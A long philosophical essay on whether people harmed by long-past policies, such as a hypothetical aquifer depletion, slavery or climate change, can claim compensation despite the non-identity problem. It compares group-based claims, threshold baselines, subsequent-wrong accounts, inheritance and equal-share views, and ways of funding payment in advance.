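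Page thinks a contractualist could accept complaints from groups. For the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, we owe justification to beings for whom things can go better or worse and who have a point of view. Page sees no insurmountable barrier to saying that some groups meet both conditions. Things can plausibly go badly for a nation, but it is much harder to believe that a nation has a point of view in Scanlon's sense, which requires there to be something it is like to be that nation. Page would need to loosen the second condition.

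### Can a people owe something to itself?

The islanders can complain about other countries' emissions. In Deplete, the nation that suffers is also the nation that made the choice. Kwan argues that a people can nonetheless owe sustainability to itself:

1. A people that claims a right to govern itself is committed to the value of its own self-government.
2. It governs itself in a territory, which consists of ecosystems as well as borders.
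3. It can't go on governing itself unless those ecosystems stay healthy enough.
4. So it owes it to itself to keep them healthy enough.

Kwan builds on the work of Indigenous scholars such as Patricia Monture-Angus, who described Indigenous sovereignty as a "right to be responsible" for land. Kwan's version also avoids Campos's objection that a duty and its matching right must exist at the same time, since the people already exists when it makes the choice.

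The duty is limited. If the nation could still govern itself with an empty aquifer, choosing Deplete would not breach the duty, even if life were much worse than under Conserve. The first step is also open to doubt, because a right to do something may not imply a duty to preserve the ability to do it. For example, a man can insist on his right to play the piano without having a duty to look after his hands.

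A further problem is whether anyone can be their own creditor. If a woman owes herself £100, she can cancel the debt whenever she likes, so it is hard to see how it binds her. For this sort of reason, some philosophers, notably Marcus Singer, have doubted that anyone has rights against themselves. Others, such as Daniel Muñoz and Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt, think we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against other people.

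Kwan thinks his argument works on either view. A people could have a duty for its own sake without a matching right. He also denies that a people can cancel the duty at will. As long as it exists, it can't permanently give up self-government, because that would deprive its future members of a say. It may dissolve itself, and if its members agreed to disperse, this duty wouldn't prevent them from using up their resources first, but they might still owe something to the territory's next inhabitants.

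The appeal to future members brings back the original puzzle, because a permanent surrender of self-government would also change who was born. Those living under it would not otherwise have existed to have a say. Kwan could reply that the people as a whole loses its voice, or that anyone who turns out to be a member has a type-based right to be heard. Both replies seem reasonable, but the second means that the people no longer owes the duty only to itself.

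So a nation may have a duty to itself, and citizens who oppose Deplete could appeal to that duty before the government chooses. But if the nation later owed itself compensation, the woman at 50 would be a taxpayer helping to fund her own award. A group's claim is more useful when someone else has to pay, as when a company sues the directors who looted it. Kwan thinks a people has a right to *ecological integrity*, which a neighbouring country can infringe by letting pollution cross the border.

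### Do groups matter apart from their members?

Kwan also discusses what he calls the *persistent individualist objection*. Suppose a people's right to govern itself is one that its members hold jointly, so that the people has no interests except theirs. If Deplete makes none of the members worse off, it seems that it can't make the people worse off either.

He replies, following Johan Brännmark, that we can explain a group's interests through its members' interests without saying who the members are. He adds that a people's claims can't depend on its members' particular identities, because a people helps decide who its members will be, for example through immigration policy. But this shows only that a claim can persist when the membership changes. If all the interests at stake belong to members, a wrong still requires that some member's interests suffer, and referring to "the members" in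 general doesn't make any of them worse off. Reiman's argument about "the people alive in 200 years" had the same weakness.

Kwan falls back on threshold harm, under which Deplete would harm future members if it left them without the healthy ecosystems they need to govern themselves. This could work, but the threshold would then explain the harm, which the appeal to the group was supposed to do.

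A defender of group rights can instead deny that groups matter only through their members. Page sides with the philosopher Charles Taylor against Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka argues that cultures matter because they give individuals meaningful choices about how to live. Taylor objects that this reason might justify helping people trapped in a declining culture now, but not keeping the culture alive for indefinite future generations, as many communities want. Page adds that many people find it worse when deaths wipe out a small indigenous community than when the same number of unrelated people die.

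I find neither point decisive, because both could be explained by what individuals value.

 

Suppose a language fades over 200 years because parents freely choose another one for their children. Suppose also that everyone is comfortable in the new language and nobody minds the change. It is hard to find a victim here. When the loss of a language does seem to wrong someone, the reason may be that people were still attached to it.

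### From harm to a group to harm to its members

Herstein agrees with the individualists that groups don't matter morally in themselves. He thinks groups have interests that a wrong can set back, but that no one is owed repair unless the wrong also harms particular people. He therefore rejects a shorter argument from the political theorist James Fishkin, who suggested compensating "the members of the group" because they are worse off than its members would otherwise have been. Herstein considers this argument incomplete because no actual person has become worse off.

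His own argument concerns historic wrongs such as slavery and the seizure of Maori land. It has five steps:

1. The wrong made a group worse off, and the group is still worse off today.
2. Some harms to a group are in themselves harms to the people attached to it.
3. Some attachments are part of who a person is.
4. When a harm affects an interest of this kind, benefits to her other interests do not cancel it, even if one of those benefits is her existence.
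5. So the wrong harms her, although she would not have existed without it.

Herstein calls this *constitutive harm*.

The first step requires that the group last and still be harmed, because a group that has fully recovered has no present harm to pass on to its members. For Deplete, the nation would have to survive for 200 years and still be suffering from the loss of the aquifer.

To support the second step, Herstein imagines a man for whom being a Harvard graduate is an important part of his social identity. It is bad for him if the university loses its prestige, even if his career doesn't suffer, but not if the cafeteria changes its menu. Herstein also notes that many Germans born after the Second World War feel shame about the Holocaust. He treats such feelings as a sign, but not proof, that a group's fate can affect its members, since people can be mistaken about what is good or bad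 for them.

It is plausible that a loss to a nation harms its members, but we can't assume it harms all of them. Herstein points out that a setback to apartheid society could be bad for a white South African and good for a black one, even if both were deeply attached to their country.

In the third step, "who a person is" means her answer to the question "Who am I?", which might be that she is a mother, a Catholic and a Mexican. It doesn't mean her numerical identity, which is what matters in the non-identity problem. The step is true of many people, but not everyone. A 50-year-old who cared nothing for her nation might suffer no constitutive harm, while a recent immigrant who had come to identify with it might suffer such harm.

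The argument depends most on the fourth step. An opponent can say that an interest, however central, is still only one interest, and that a good life could outweigh a setback to it. Herstein answers that the opponent is picturing a person who stands apart from her interests and adds them up. If her people's misfortune is part of who she is, then that misfortune already harms the person who enjoys the benefits of existing.

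Suppose a vandal slashed a village's altarpiece a century ago, and the uproar brought together a couple whose great-granddaughter, Anna, has devoted her life to the altarpiece. Herstein seems right that the damage is bad for Anna, and that her pleasure in being alive doesn't make it less bad. But the vandal did not make things worse for Anna than they would otherwise have been, because without him she would not have existed.

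Herstein therefore has to do more than refuse to offset the harm against the benefit of existence. He also has to give up the comparative test for Anna herself, as Harman does when she counts pain or disease as a harm. He adds a comparison that can still be made, between the altarpiece as it is and as it would have been. In Deplete, the comparison would be between the nation's condition under the two policies. It would give people at 65 a complaint too, if the damage to their nation was severe enough. Critics can still ask why causing Anna to exist with a damaged altarpiece wrongs her, when she could not have existed with an intact one.

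The argument is stronger when the complaint is about a failure to repair. If someone can restore the altarpiece today and has a duty to, refusing makes Anna worse off than she would otherwise be. She already exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. The same holds for a woman who identifies with a nation that others have a duty to restore.

### What a group's claim leaves out

A nation can flourish while its members do badly. Suppose that after 200 years of Deplete the country has a famous culture, a stable parliament and a powerful army, but its people live at 50. The nation may have no complaint, though its members might still have individual claims, such as a right to a decent minimum, which would be their only grounds for complaint.

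The group's interests can also conflict with those of some members. Herstein notes that what is good for black women may clash with what is good for the wider African American community. A government could likewise restore a nation's monuments while its poorest citizens went without water. The nation's claim should not replace theirs. De-Shalit insists that members must be free to criticise and leave their community, which gives them some protection but doesn't guarantee them enough to live on.

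Climate change affects all of humanity, which already exists and would probably exist under most climate policies. But humanity is harder to treat as the victim than a nation is, because it lacks the features that make a nation look like a single party. Kwan objects to treating generations as political communities because they don't see themselves that way and have no institutions for deciding together, and much the same is true of humanity. De-Shalit puts very remote people outside the community. He compares our duties to them with the duty many Westerners feel to help starving people in Somalia, with whom they share no communal ties.

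Even if humanity were a group with interests of its own, it would have no one else to claim compensation from. A more promising reply is that many smaller peoples, such as Page's islanders, each have a claim against the countries that did most of the damage. That reply would leave out anyone who doesn't belong to a lasting people, or whose people was not harmed.

### Peoples that a wrong created

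The non-identity problem can also arise for groups. Suppose the shortage drives families from a dozen farming regions into camps on the coast. Over several generations they develop their own dialect, songs and council, and come to see themselves as a people, the Coasters. Like the Shortage Generation, the Coasters would not have existed under Conserve, so the displacement can't have made them worse off as a people.

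Page calls this the *extended non-identity problem*. He concedes that his group-centred view can't support an objection to a policy on behalf of a community the policy created. He thinks such cases are much rarer than cases involving individuals, because nations and cultures usually outlive their members many times over. That is a fair point about the next century or two, but over a thousand years a policy could easily affect which peoples exist.

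Herstein discusses the African American community, which would not have existed, or would have been radically different, without the slave trade. He gives two reasons why the community could still have been harmed. First, slavery consisted of many wrongs over centuries, and the later ones harmed a community that already existed. Second, drawing on the philosopher George Sher, he argues that even if the original wrongs harmed only individuals, the continuing failure to repair that harm became, over time, a harm to the community they formed.

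Both replies are persuasive for slavery but less helpful to the Coasters. The Coasters could object to any pumping the government did after they had become a people, but there was none if the aquifer was already empty when the first families left. The reply about repair requires the first victims to have had a claim of their own, as enslaved people plainly did. The first families in the camps, however, owed their existence to Deplete, so they would need another kind of claim, such as a right not to live below the decent minimum.

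The Coasters could also base a claim on the losses of older groups. Some of the families may have belonged to a farming people that existed before Deplete and broke up when its land dried out. The Coasters might inherit part of that people's claim for what it lost, and they would not then have to show that they themselves would have been better off without the displacement.

The group solution therefore fails for the act that created a people, but it can still apply to what happens to that people afterwards. If the government promised the Coasters a water supply and then diverted it to a richer city, it would wrong a people that already existed. They could demand the water without wishing that Deplete had never happened.

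## What would full compensation restore?

If a government diverts water it had promised to the Coasters, we know how much they lost because the promise specified the amount. Choosing Deplete broke no such promise, so we can measure a loss only by comparing the people at 50 with something else.

Sher (2005) notes in *Transgenerational Compensation* that many people think compensation should leave the victim as well off as if nobody had wronged him. The philosopher Robert Nozick had stated a more exact rule, and Winterbottom (2012) points out in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* that Sher added the word "wrongful" to it. Under the amended rule, a payment fully compensates a woman for someone's wrongful action if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the action. Without the added word, the rule would require a baker who opens a better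 shop to compensate her rival.

The rule usually works well. If a careless driver destroys £2,000 of a market trader's stock and costs her £500 in sales, he owes her £2,500. She existed before the crash and would have existed without it, so we can compare what she has now with what she would have had.

### A world without the claimant

The political theorist James Fishkin, in a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), applied the rule to Alex Haley, the American writer who traced his family's history in *Roots*. Slavers had kidnapped Haley's ancestors in West Africa. To compensate Haley fully, we would have to make him as well off as he would have been if they had left his ancestors alone. But then his ancestors would have had different descendants, so full compensation would restore a world in which Haley never existed.

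The woman at 50 has the same difficulty, because she has no definable loss. If never existing counts as zero, Deplete left her 50 points better off, and the driver's rule would require her to pay the planners. If never existing has no value, not even zero, as Heyd thinks, there is nothing to subtract her 50 from.

Wheeler (1997) concludes in *Reparations Reconstructed* that we can't reasonably apply the concept of compensation to wrongs committed generations ago. He still thinks the wrongdoers' descendants can have special reasons to benefit the victims' descendants, once we describe the payers and recipients differently.

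Fishkin considered dropping the requirement that the same person appear in both worlds, so that we could compare how well people live in each, whoever they are. But he saw that this gives Haley no particular claim, since the money might do more good for the victims of a recent earthquake. Much worse, it implies that nobody could object if someone painlessly replaced all of a book's readers with new people who would get more out of life, because only the level of welfare would matter, and not whose it is.

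So a useful baseline has to say something about this woman in particular, without describing the life *she* would have had under Conserve.

### Ten points, to reach the decent minimum

Full compensation might bring people up to the level below which nobody should live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls the person in Fishkin's case Robert, explains that on a threshold account he is fully compensated once he no longer falls below that level. If the minimum is 60, each of the 10 million people at 50 can claim 10 points, for a total of 100 million. If Deplete leads to lives at 65, they can claim nothing.

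Robert must also show that the wrong done to his ancestors led to his being below the standard. His claim differs from an ordinary claim to help because of this link. Likewise, the woman at 50 differs from her equally poor neighbours in the natural drought because she can trace her shortfall to a choice.

However, the size of her claim has little to do with the size of the damage. Suppose another country would have had people at 61 if it had conserved, but has different people at 50 because it didn't. They can also claim 10 points each, although the gap between their country's two futures is 11 points and the gap in Deplete is 30. Or suppose a lucky invention lifts everyone under Deplete to 60. From then on they have no shortfall for anyone to make up, even though no one has compensated them, whereas a thief would still have to return a stolen bicycle if its owner won the lottery.

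Winterbottom would deny that the 10 points are compensation. He argues that a duty to repair harm makes sense only if harm means being worse off than one would have been, and he takes as his baseline what would have happened if the wrongdoer had just barely done his duty. By this measure, a passer-by who fails to save a drowning swimmer harms him only if he had a duty to save him. Otherwise he merely fails to benefit him. The planners who chose Deplete would have done their duty by choosing Conserve, so the baseline in their case is a world in which the woman never exists.

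A defender of the threshold can reply that the planners had a duty not to create people below 60. She already exists, but someone can still fulfil part of that duty by bringing her up to 60. It seems reasonable to call this repair, though doing so assumes that she has a right to the minimum.

### Thirty points, to match the same group under Conserve

If the nation is the claimant, we can compare its actual condition with the one it would otherwise have been in. It would have had people at 80 but has people at 50, so the gap is 30 points per person, or 300 million in total. If it had people at 65 instead, the gap would be 15 points per person, or 150 million in total. Unlike the threshold, this baseline gives a larger award for greater damage, and it doesn't drop to zero at 60.

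The figure of 30 depends on the population being the same size either way. Suppose that Deplete leads to 18 million people at 50, perhaps because the early boom encouraged large families. Here are three ways to measure the nation's loss.

| What we count | Conserve: 10 million at 80 | Deplete: 18 million at 50 | The nation's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 800 million | 900 million | None (a gain of 100 million) |
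| Average welfare | 80 | 50 | 30 a head, or 540 million to close the gap |
| Total shortfall below 60 | 0 | 180 million | 180 million |

On the first measure, the larger nation has no claim to compensation, even though everyone in it is poorer than anyone would have been under Conserve. The measure can also go wrong in the other direction. If Deplete led to 6 million people at 90, total welfare would be 540 million, and the nation could claim 260 million points even though all its citizens would be richer than anyone would have been under Conserve.

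Averages avoid both results, but choosing the average because it gives a sensible award doesn't explain why a nation has an interest in its average. According to *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, Heyd argues that appealing to groups doesn't get around the non-identity problem. He seems right about this use of groups, since 30 is the difference between two sets of people. A nation that lost its homeland or its language has a better case, but the award should then be whatever would restore those things, and there is no reason to expect that to be 30 points per person.

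### When the group wouldn't have existed either

Fishkin thought a group might have a claim even if the wrong created it. He had earlier thought the identity problem defeated group claims as well as individual ones. He changed his mind because a group's nonexistence, unlike a person's, still leaves people whose lives we can examine. He suggested that without slavery and discrimination, America might have had no distinct racial groups, just individuals with various ancestries. The baseline for compensation is how well people who would otherwise have counted as members of the group would have lived in that society.

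For the Coasters, the people whom the shortage drove together in the camps, the baseline would be the lives that farming families would have had under Conserve, at 80 points. Each Coaster could then claim 30 points, although neither the individual Coasters nor the Coasters as a people would have existed under Conserve.

Fishkin admitted that the people in the just society would be different individuals, and he thought that anyone who defends group compensation has to accept this. But in an ordinary group claim, the group itself exists on both sides of the comparison, whereas here no party does. It is hard to see why the Coasters should be compensated for the difference between their lives and those of farmers who never lived.

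The philosopher Ramon Das instead looks for a baseline within the claimant's own generation, by asking whether she would be better off if the other group had brought her up. He thinks this works for some historic wrongs, but not so well for slavery in the United States, because it is far from obvious that a black child would do better with a white family in a mostly white neighbourhood. Under Deplete, the people who gained lived in earlier centuries and could not have raised the woman at 50. A prosperous neighbouring country could have raised her, but the same is true of the people in the drought.

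A group award also has to reach particular people. Fishkin imagined the German government paying compensation for the Holocaust mainly to Jews in America who had escaped it, and called this a travesty. He would give an award mainly to the group's neediest members, on the assumption that the injustice caused their need.

Suppose half of the 10 million people under Deplete live at 30 and half at 70. The average is still 50, so the nation can still claim 300 million points. An equal payment of 30 points each would raise the two halves to 60 and 100. Giving the poorer half 50 points each and the richer half 10 would use the same total and bring everyone to 80. On the threshold baseline, the poorer half could claim 30 points each and the richer half nothing, for a total of 150 million. That is more than the 100 million they could claim if everyone lived at 50, because surpluses above the minimum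 don't offset shortfalls below it.

### A new wrong in each generation

Another approach keeps the usual rule and applies it to a different wrong. A subsequent wrong is a later failure to repair an earlier one, and it may harm people who already exist when it occurs. Sher and the philosopher Bernard Boxill developed the idea separately. Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, describes Boxill's case of Tom and Beulah, two slaves who win their freedom but receive no compensation, and who then have a daughter, Eulah. The argument runs as follows:

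1. The government owes Tom and Beulah compensation for enslaving them.
2. It wrongs them again every day that it doesn't pay.
3. It still owes them the money after they have conceived Eulah.
4. If it had paid them then, they could have given her a better life.
5. She would still have been the same person, so the failure to pay made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
6. So the government owes Eulah compensation of her own. If it doesn't pay her, the argument starts again with her children.

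The third step is crucial. If the government had paid a year before Eulah's conception, her parents might have moved house or changed jobs, and would almost certainly have had a different child. Eulah would then be in Haley's position. But a payment made the day after her conception can change her whole childhood without changing who she is.

The same restriction limits what she can claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Eulah's well-being is 50 and would have been 62 if her parents had received the money just after her conception. Her loss is 12 points. A child born to a couple who had never been enslaved might have had a well-being of 80, but that child would not have been Eulah, so Eulah can't claim the 30-point difference.

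Claims may then shrink with each generation. If each child would have received half the benefit of a payment to her parents, Eulah's loss of 12 becomes 6 for her son and 3 for her granddaughter. By the seventh generation it is less than a fifth of a point. Sher also thinks that the wrongdoer need not answer for everything that follows from the wrong, since some of it results from choices for which the victims or their descendants are responsible. Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, asks a related question, whether a group's compensation should depend on how its members responded to the wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, what the wrongdoers' descendants owe could also increase if they keep inheriting the gains, because the inequality between the two families may then last or grow.

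### Can an unpaid debt get smaller?

Butt argues that it can't, at least for the wrongdoer. He describes a gambler who is owed compensation and who, every birthday for ten years, bets all his money on number 13 and loses. If the wrongdoer had paid at once, the gambler would have lost that money too. But the wrongdoer was also refusing to pay ten seconds after the last bet, and is still refusing today, and each refusal is a separate wrong.

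A debt can also grow while it goes unpaid, though. Butt's other example is a woman injured by a hit-and-run driver just before she was due to start a medical degree. Prompt payment would have covered her treatment and let her start the degree. Because the driver doesn't pay, she ends up in a worse job, and he now owes her much more than the original hospital bill. Butt doesn't think victims should always be able to pick the most profitable moment. Otherwise someone owed £10 could ask her debtor every day to put it on a bet at 20 to 1, and claim £200 on the day the bet would have won.

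This affects descendants because Butt can choose a moment after the child's conception. Suppose a man injures a woman and leaves her in pain for five years, though he could have ended it. Fair compensation for the pain would be £10,000. On her deathbed she begs him to pay so that she can leave the money to her daughter, but he refuses. Butt thinks the daughter can claim £10,000, either because she has inherited the debt or because the refusal deprived her of the inheritance.

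The deathbed baseline also avoids much of the guesswork. Waldron, a critic of many historical claims, argued that there is no fact about what people would freely have done with money they never received. In an example Winterbottom quotes, Waldron confidently predicts that his aunt will leave her estate to Amnesty International, but she leaves it to a home for stray dogs. If we imagine the payment arriving moments before death, we can usually assume it would have gone to whoever inherited everything else.

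### Whose loss counts?

Even if Tom and Beulah would have spent the money on Eulah, they might have been free not to. In that case, perhaps she has only missed out on good luck. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, answers that children can claim only the gains that the wrongdoer *unjustly* denied them. As Winterbottom explains the proposal, parents have a duty to bring their children up to a certain level of welfare, and a child has a right to as much of the money as that takes. If the level is 60, Eulah can claim 10 of her 12 points, because her parents could have kept the money that would have provided the other 2.

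Winterbottom thinks Cohen has misread the original argument. On Boxill's version, it is enough that the government wrongs somebody and Eulah is worse off as a result, even if it violates none of her rights. It also doesn't seem to matter that her parents had a choice. Winterbottom imagines a governor who is about to spare a prisoner's life when the prisoner's enemy forces her to let the execution go ahead. The governor was free to refuse mercy, but the prisoner's family still has a strong claim against the enemy.

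The example is persuasive about choice, but the enemy also wrongs the prisoner by bringing about his death, so it doesn't show that anyone who loses out from a wrong to someone else can demand payment. If Tom and Beulah would have spent part of the money on piano lessons, the piano teacher is worse off too, but the example doesn't show that the teacher is owed compensation.

Herstein (2008), in *Historic Justice and the Non-Identity Problem*, objects more generally that the subsequent-wrong account can't distinguish the victims' descendants from other people who happened to have an interest in the victims being paid. Cohen's restriction helps here because Eulah, unlike the piano teacher, had a right to her parents' support, but it also leaves descendants with a smaller claim.

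Herstein has two further criticisms. One is that the account gives the wrong reason for compensation. Descendants of enslaved people say that *slavery* harmed them, but on this account the harm came from repeated failures to pay compensation. Herstein describes the account fairly, but this may not be a serious defect, since the unpaid compensation was owed for slavery.

His other criticism is that the account can't deal with harms that skip generations. If a wrong leaves the children unharmed and injures only the great-grandchildren, there is no unpaid debt to the children for anyone to pass on. Winterbottom replies that slavery did not lie dormant for generations like a virus before it harmed people, so most historic injustices don't have this structure. Deplete does have it, because it makes people better off for two centuries.

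### What if the first victims owe their existence to the wrong?

The slavers' first victims existed before anyone kidnapped them, so they have a claim under the usual rule, and their descendants can base their own claims on it. The first victims of Deplete are the people at 50, who would never have been born under Conserve. If they have no claim against the planners, no one commits a subsequent wrong by failing to compensate them.

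The chain can begin if we accept some other baseline, such as a decent minimum of 60. Suppose the woman at 50 has a claim to 10 points because she is below that minimum, and her country refuses to pay. She then has a son, who also lives at 50 but would have lived at 55 if the country had paid her after his conception. The refusal has therefore left him 5 points worse off than he would have been. He also has his own claim to 10 points for being below the minimum, but he can't add the two together, because raising him to 60 would already cover the 5. The subsequent-wrong account therefore gives a second reason to pay him but doesn't increase the amount he is owed. If Deplete had led to lives at 65, his mother would have had no threshold claim to start the chain.

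Another approach is to look for wrongs after the original choice. In Butt's *'The Polluter Pays'*, a company's pollution leaves two children with physical defects. The first was conceived just before the pollution and the second soon after, in circumstances the pollution affected. Only the first child seems to have been harmed, but Butt finds it very counterintuitive that only she should be compensated.

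Deplete would produce many such pairs, because a country empties an aquifer through many decisions. Suppose the government could stop pumping in year 195 but doesn't, and stopping would have given a five-year-old girl a life at 56 instead of 50. She can claim 6 points for that decision. A boy conceived the following year has no claim against that decision, but he may have a smaller one against the decision to keep pumping in year 197. Someone conceived after the water runs out has no claim of this kind, even though she may suffer the most.

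She could complain if the country had a duty to refill the aquifer and neglected it during her lifetime. Her complaint would then be against her contemporaries. Butt (2006), in *Nations, Overlapping Generations and Historic Injustice*, argues that a nation's membership changes only gradually, so a nation that refused to repair a wrong last year can't disclaim responsibility for the refusal this year because some of its citizens are new. In his example, 95 per cent of the citizens are the same people. But the nation still needs a reason to owe the refill, and that reason has to come from the minimum, the nation's own loss or some claim on the water itself.

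### Asking for the thing instead of the welfare

Claims to property don't require us to know how well anyone would have lived without the wrong. If a thief takes a painting and his grandson still has it, the owner's granddaughter can ask for it back. It makes no difference whether she is rich or poor, or that she exists only because her grandparents met through the theft. Butt notes that this is why many writers prefer inheritance to compensation as a basis for historical claims.

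Its main limitation is that it applies only when somebody has taken a possession, so, as the philosopher Janna Thompson observes, descendants can claim nothing for the murder or torture of their forebears. Old titles may also lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an example of Waldron's in which one group wrongly starts using another group's waterhole. After an ecological disaster, justice requires the owners to share the water, even with the intruders. If Waldron is right, people who inherit a claim to an aquifer might have to share it with thirsty neighbours whose ancestors had no right to it.

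Ordinary inheritance gives the people at 50 very little. If the aquifer belonged to the generation that chose Deplete, that generation used up its own water and didn't rob its heirs, just as a man who spends his own savings doesn't rob his. The people at 50 would be owed more only if they had a share of the aquifer from the start.

Dennis (2014), in *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, argues that later generations have as strong a claim to natural resources as earlier ones. He separates the natural part of a thing from the labour in it. If Edith casts a lump of gold into a ring, the ring exists because of her, but the gold doesn't. Nobody's work accounts for the existence of natural resources, so there is no reason to give one person a larger share of them than another. Arriving early doesn't justify a larger share either. Dennis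 imagines castaways on an empty island, where Roberta arrives two days before the rest and fences off a quarter of the land. The others can accept that she owns the work she put in and still deny that she owns the land. Earlier generations are in Roberta's position, and later ones cannot arrive first.

On this view, people may use up resources like oil as long as they leave later generations other goods that they will find just as useful for living a good life, such as medical advances or better buildings. Each generation inherits, and must pass on, a "Commonwealth" of the remaining resources plus whatever earlier people left to make up for the missing ones.

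Suppose the water would have been worth £50 billion to the people alive in 200 years, and earlier generations left them £20 billion of desalination plants to make up for it. They are still owed £30 billion, or £3,000 each if there are 10 million of them, whether they live at 50, 65 or even 85. If there are 18 million, the total stays the same and each share falls to about £1,667. We can calculate this without deciding whether a nation's welfare is a total or an average.

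The woman at 50 is asking for the missing part of a share that belongs to whoever is alive, just as Mia asked the trustee to replace the money in her grandmother's fund. Dennis's baseline is therefore the most promising one for people above the decent minimum. It supplies the premise that Brown Weiss's trust lacked, but only for those who accept that no generation has a better claim to the earth than another. Dennis's substitutes could also preserve the range of opportunities Parfit cared about.

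The claim takes no account of need, so a very rich generation could demand as much as a desperate one. It is also unclear who the shares belong to. Dennis allows for dividing resources within a country or, ideally, across the world. If they were divided across the world, most of the £30 billion would belong to people who live nowhere near the aquifer.

The hardest question is what counts as compensation. Suppose the earlier generations also discovered a cure for malaria. If they would have found it under Conserve too, it seems wrong to count it as compensation for the lost water, since later people would have had both the cure and the water. To decide what counts, we have to compare the two futures again, this time by what people inherit in each. We can do that even if the heirs are different people.

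The baselines give these results for Deplete, using the invented figures above and a population of 10 million.

| Baseline | Who can claim | Amount if lives are at 50 | Amount if lives are at 65 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own situation without Deplete | Each person | No definable loss | No definable loss | She would not have existed |
| The decent minimum of 60 | Each person below it | 10 each (100 million in all) | 0 | The sum doesn't reflect the size of the damage |
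| The same group under Conserve | The nation | 30 a head (300 million) | 15 a head (150 million) | The loss depends on how we count a group's welfare |
| Payment of an earlier debt after the claimant's conception | Children of people with an unpaid claim | Whatever the payment would have added to the child's life (5 for the son above) | 0, unless the parents had some other claim | Someone must already have a claim |
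| Property that passes by inheritance | The owner's heirs | The property or its value | The same | The planners' generation may have owned the water it used |
| An equal share of natural resources | Everyone with a share | £3,000 each (£30 billion) | The same | It ignores need and assumes that all generations have an equal claim |

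## How could compensation be paid before its recipients exist?

The planners who choose Deplete will have been dead for more than a century when the woman at 50 is born. To compensate her, they would have to leave something that will last 200 years and be useful to people whose tastes they can't know.

In *Wouldn't Future People Like to Know?*, a master's thesis on compensation for climate change, Hedberg (2013) sets three tests for compensation paid in advance. Future people must find it valuable, we must be able to preserve it, and we must not already owe it to them for another reason. To illustrate the last test, he imagines that Fred borrows $100 from Betty and then scrapes her car, which costs $100 to repair. Fred can't settle both debts with a single payment of $100.

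If the planners pump out most of the aquifer, they can't count the water they leave behind as compensation, since they presumably owed later people that water anyway. For this reason, Hedberg doubts that preserving natural resources can count as compensation at all.

Putting water back is different because it restores what the country damaged. A refilled aquifer can serve every purpose the old one served, including purposes nobody foresaw. But refilling it does nothing for people who live and die during the dry years, and it isn't always possible. The ground above an empty aquifer can sink and compress it, so that it never holds as much water again.

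### Same ends or other ends

Most payments replace the lost thing with something else. *Theories of compensation* (Goodin, 2010) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Means-replacing compensation gives a person another way to pursue the same ends, as when a man who has lost a leg receives an artificial one. Ends-displacing compensation helps him pursue different ends, as when he receives a season ticket to the opera, which may leave him as well off overall but doesn't help him walk.

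Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, apply this to the caribou that some Inuit groups hunt. As a source of food, caribou are a means, and other food could replace them. But Inuit groups have said that the hunt is a central part of their way of life. If so, it is a *constituent* of something they value, and food from a shop doesn't replace it. Similarly, a desalination plant could replace an aquifer's drinking water, but not a river that the aquifer fed and a people had always fished.

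Madock (2021) argues in *The Irreplaceability of Place* that neither kind of compensation can make up for a lost homeland. Because a homeland has historical, personal and sacred value, no other territory can serve the same ends equally well, and offering people different ends may even add to the harm.

Goodin's distinction is harder to apply to people in the distant future. Page and Heyward would find out whether an object is a constituent by listening to how people talk about it, which we can't do with people who don't exist yet. Deplete would also affect what those people want. For example, children who grow up beside a dry riverbed may never want to fish.

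A further difficulty comes from Goodin's argument, in Chapman's volume, that compensation protects the expectations around which people have already built their plans. The woman at 50 never planned around a full aquifer, so his argument supports her claim less than it supports the claim of a farming people whose plans had depended on the water for centuries.

### Can capital stand in for nature?

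Dennis would tax activities that use up natural resources and spend the money on the equally useful goods he thinks we owe later generations. This assumes that such goods can make up for lost resources, which economists dispute.

In 1977 the economist John Hartwick described how a country could use up an exhaustible resource without its consumption falling. It would invest all the profit from extracting the resource in machines, buildings and other lasting capital. Each generation would then inherit less of the resource and more capital. The result depends on several assumptions, including that capital can replace the resource well enough.

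Suppose a country's output is the square root of the product of its capital and its water. With 100 units of each, output is 100. If water falls to 25, raising capital to 400 keeps output at 100. Now suppose instead that every machine needs one unit of water to run. With 25 units of water, the country can run only 25 machines, and building more is useless. Critics of Hartwick's rule, notably the ecological economist Herman Daly, think that production often needs capital and nature together in this way. For example, more boats don't increase the catch when there are too few fish.

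Who is right depends on the resource and what people use it for. Desalination can produce drinking water for a country with a coast and enough energy. However, a plant lasts only a few decades, so seven generations would have to keep rebuilding it. Even if consumption never fell, the fishing people would still have lost their river.

### Knowledge as payment

Hedberg proposes that we compensate the victims of climate change partly with knowledge. He compares knowledge to clean water, which every lasting society needs. People have passed knowledge on for thousands of years, and giving it to one person leaves no less for anyone else. Unlike a sum of money, a method for growing crops in dry soil is as useful to each person however many people there are.

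Knowledge also has to pass the test that Fred failed, which is that compensation can't be something we already owe. Hedberg considers whether we already owe future people knowledge, either to repay what earlier generations gave us or to avoid free-riding on their work. He concludes that such arguments support at most a duty to maintain what we know. Improving it would go beyond that duty, so the improvements could count as compensation.

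Someone might object that we would have made those improvements anyway. Hedberg replies that our present efforts are not enough, given how much harm climate change will do. He adds that an official policy of compensation would show that we accept responsibility, even if it changed nothing else.

The first reply is better than the second. If Fred was already going to give Betty $100 for her birthday, he can't relabel the present as payment for her car, however sincerely he accepts responsibility. She would still be $100 short. Similarly, only research that people do *because* of the depletion can make up for it.

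Knowledge is also poorly targeted compensation, since it helps the people in the neighbouring drought as much as the people at 50. Hedberg accepts that most of the money should go to more direct relief, such as food for people whose crops fail. He values knowledge mainly because we will never be able to identify every victim.

### A fund that lasts 200 years

Money is more flexible. Hedberg discusses a proposal by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon for a fund to which future people could apply if past emissions had harmed them. The fund could pay for whatever they turned out to need, but only if it was still for sale. In a famine, for example, money may only raise the price of the scarce food.

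Suppose the planners want to deliver £10 billion in today's money in 200 years, enough to give £1,000 to each of 10 million people. At a return of 1 per cent a year above inflation, a deposit grows to 7.3 times its original value in that time, so they would have to deposit about £1.4 billion. At 2 per cent, it grows to 52 times its original value, and about £190 million would be enough.

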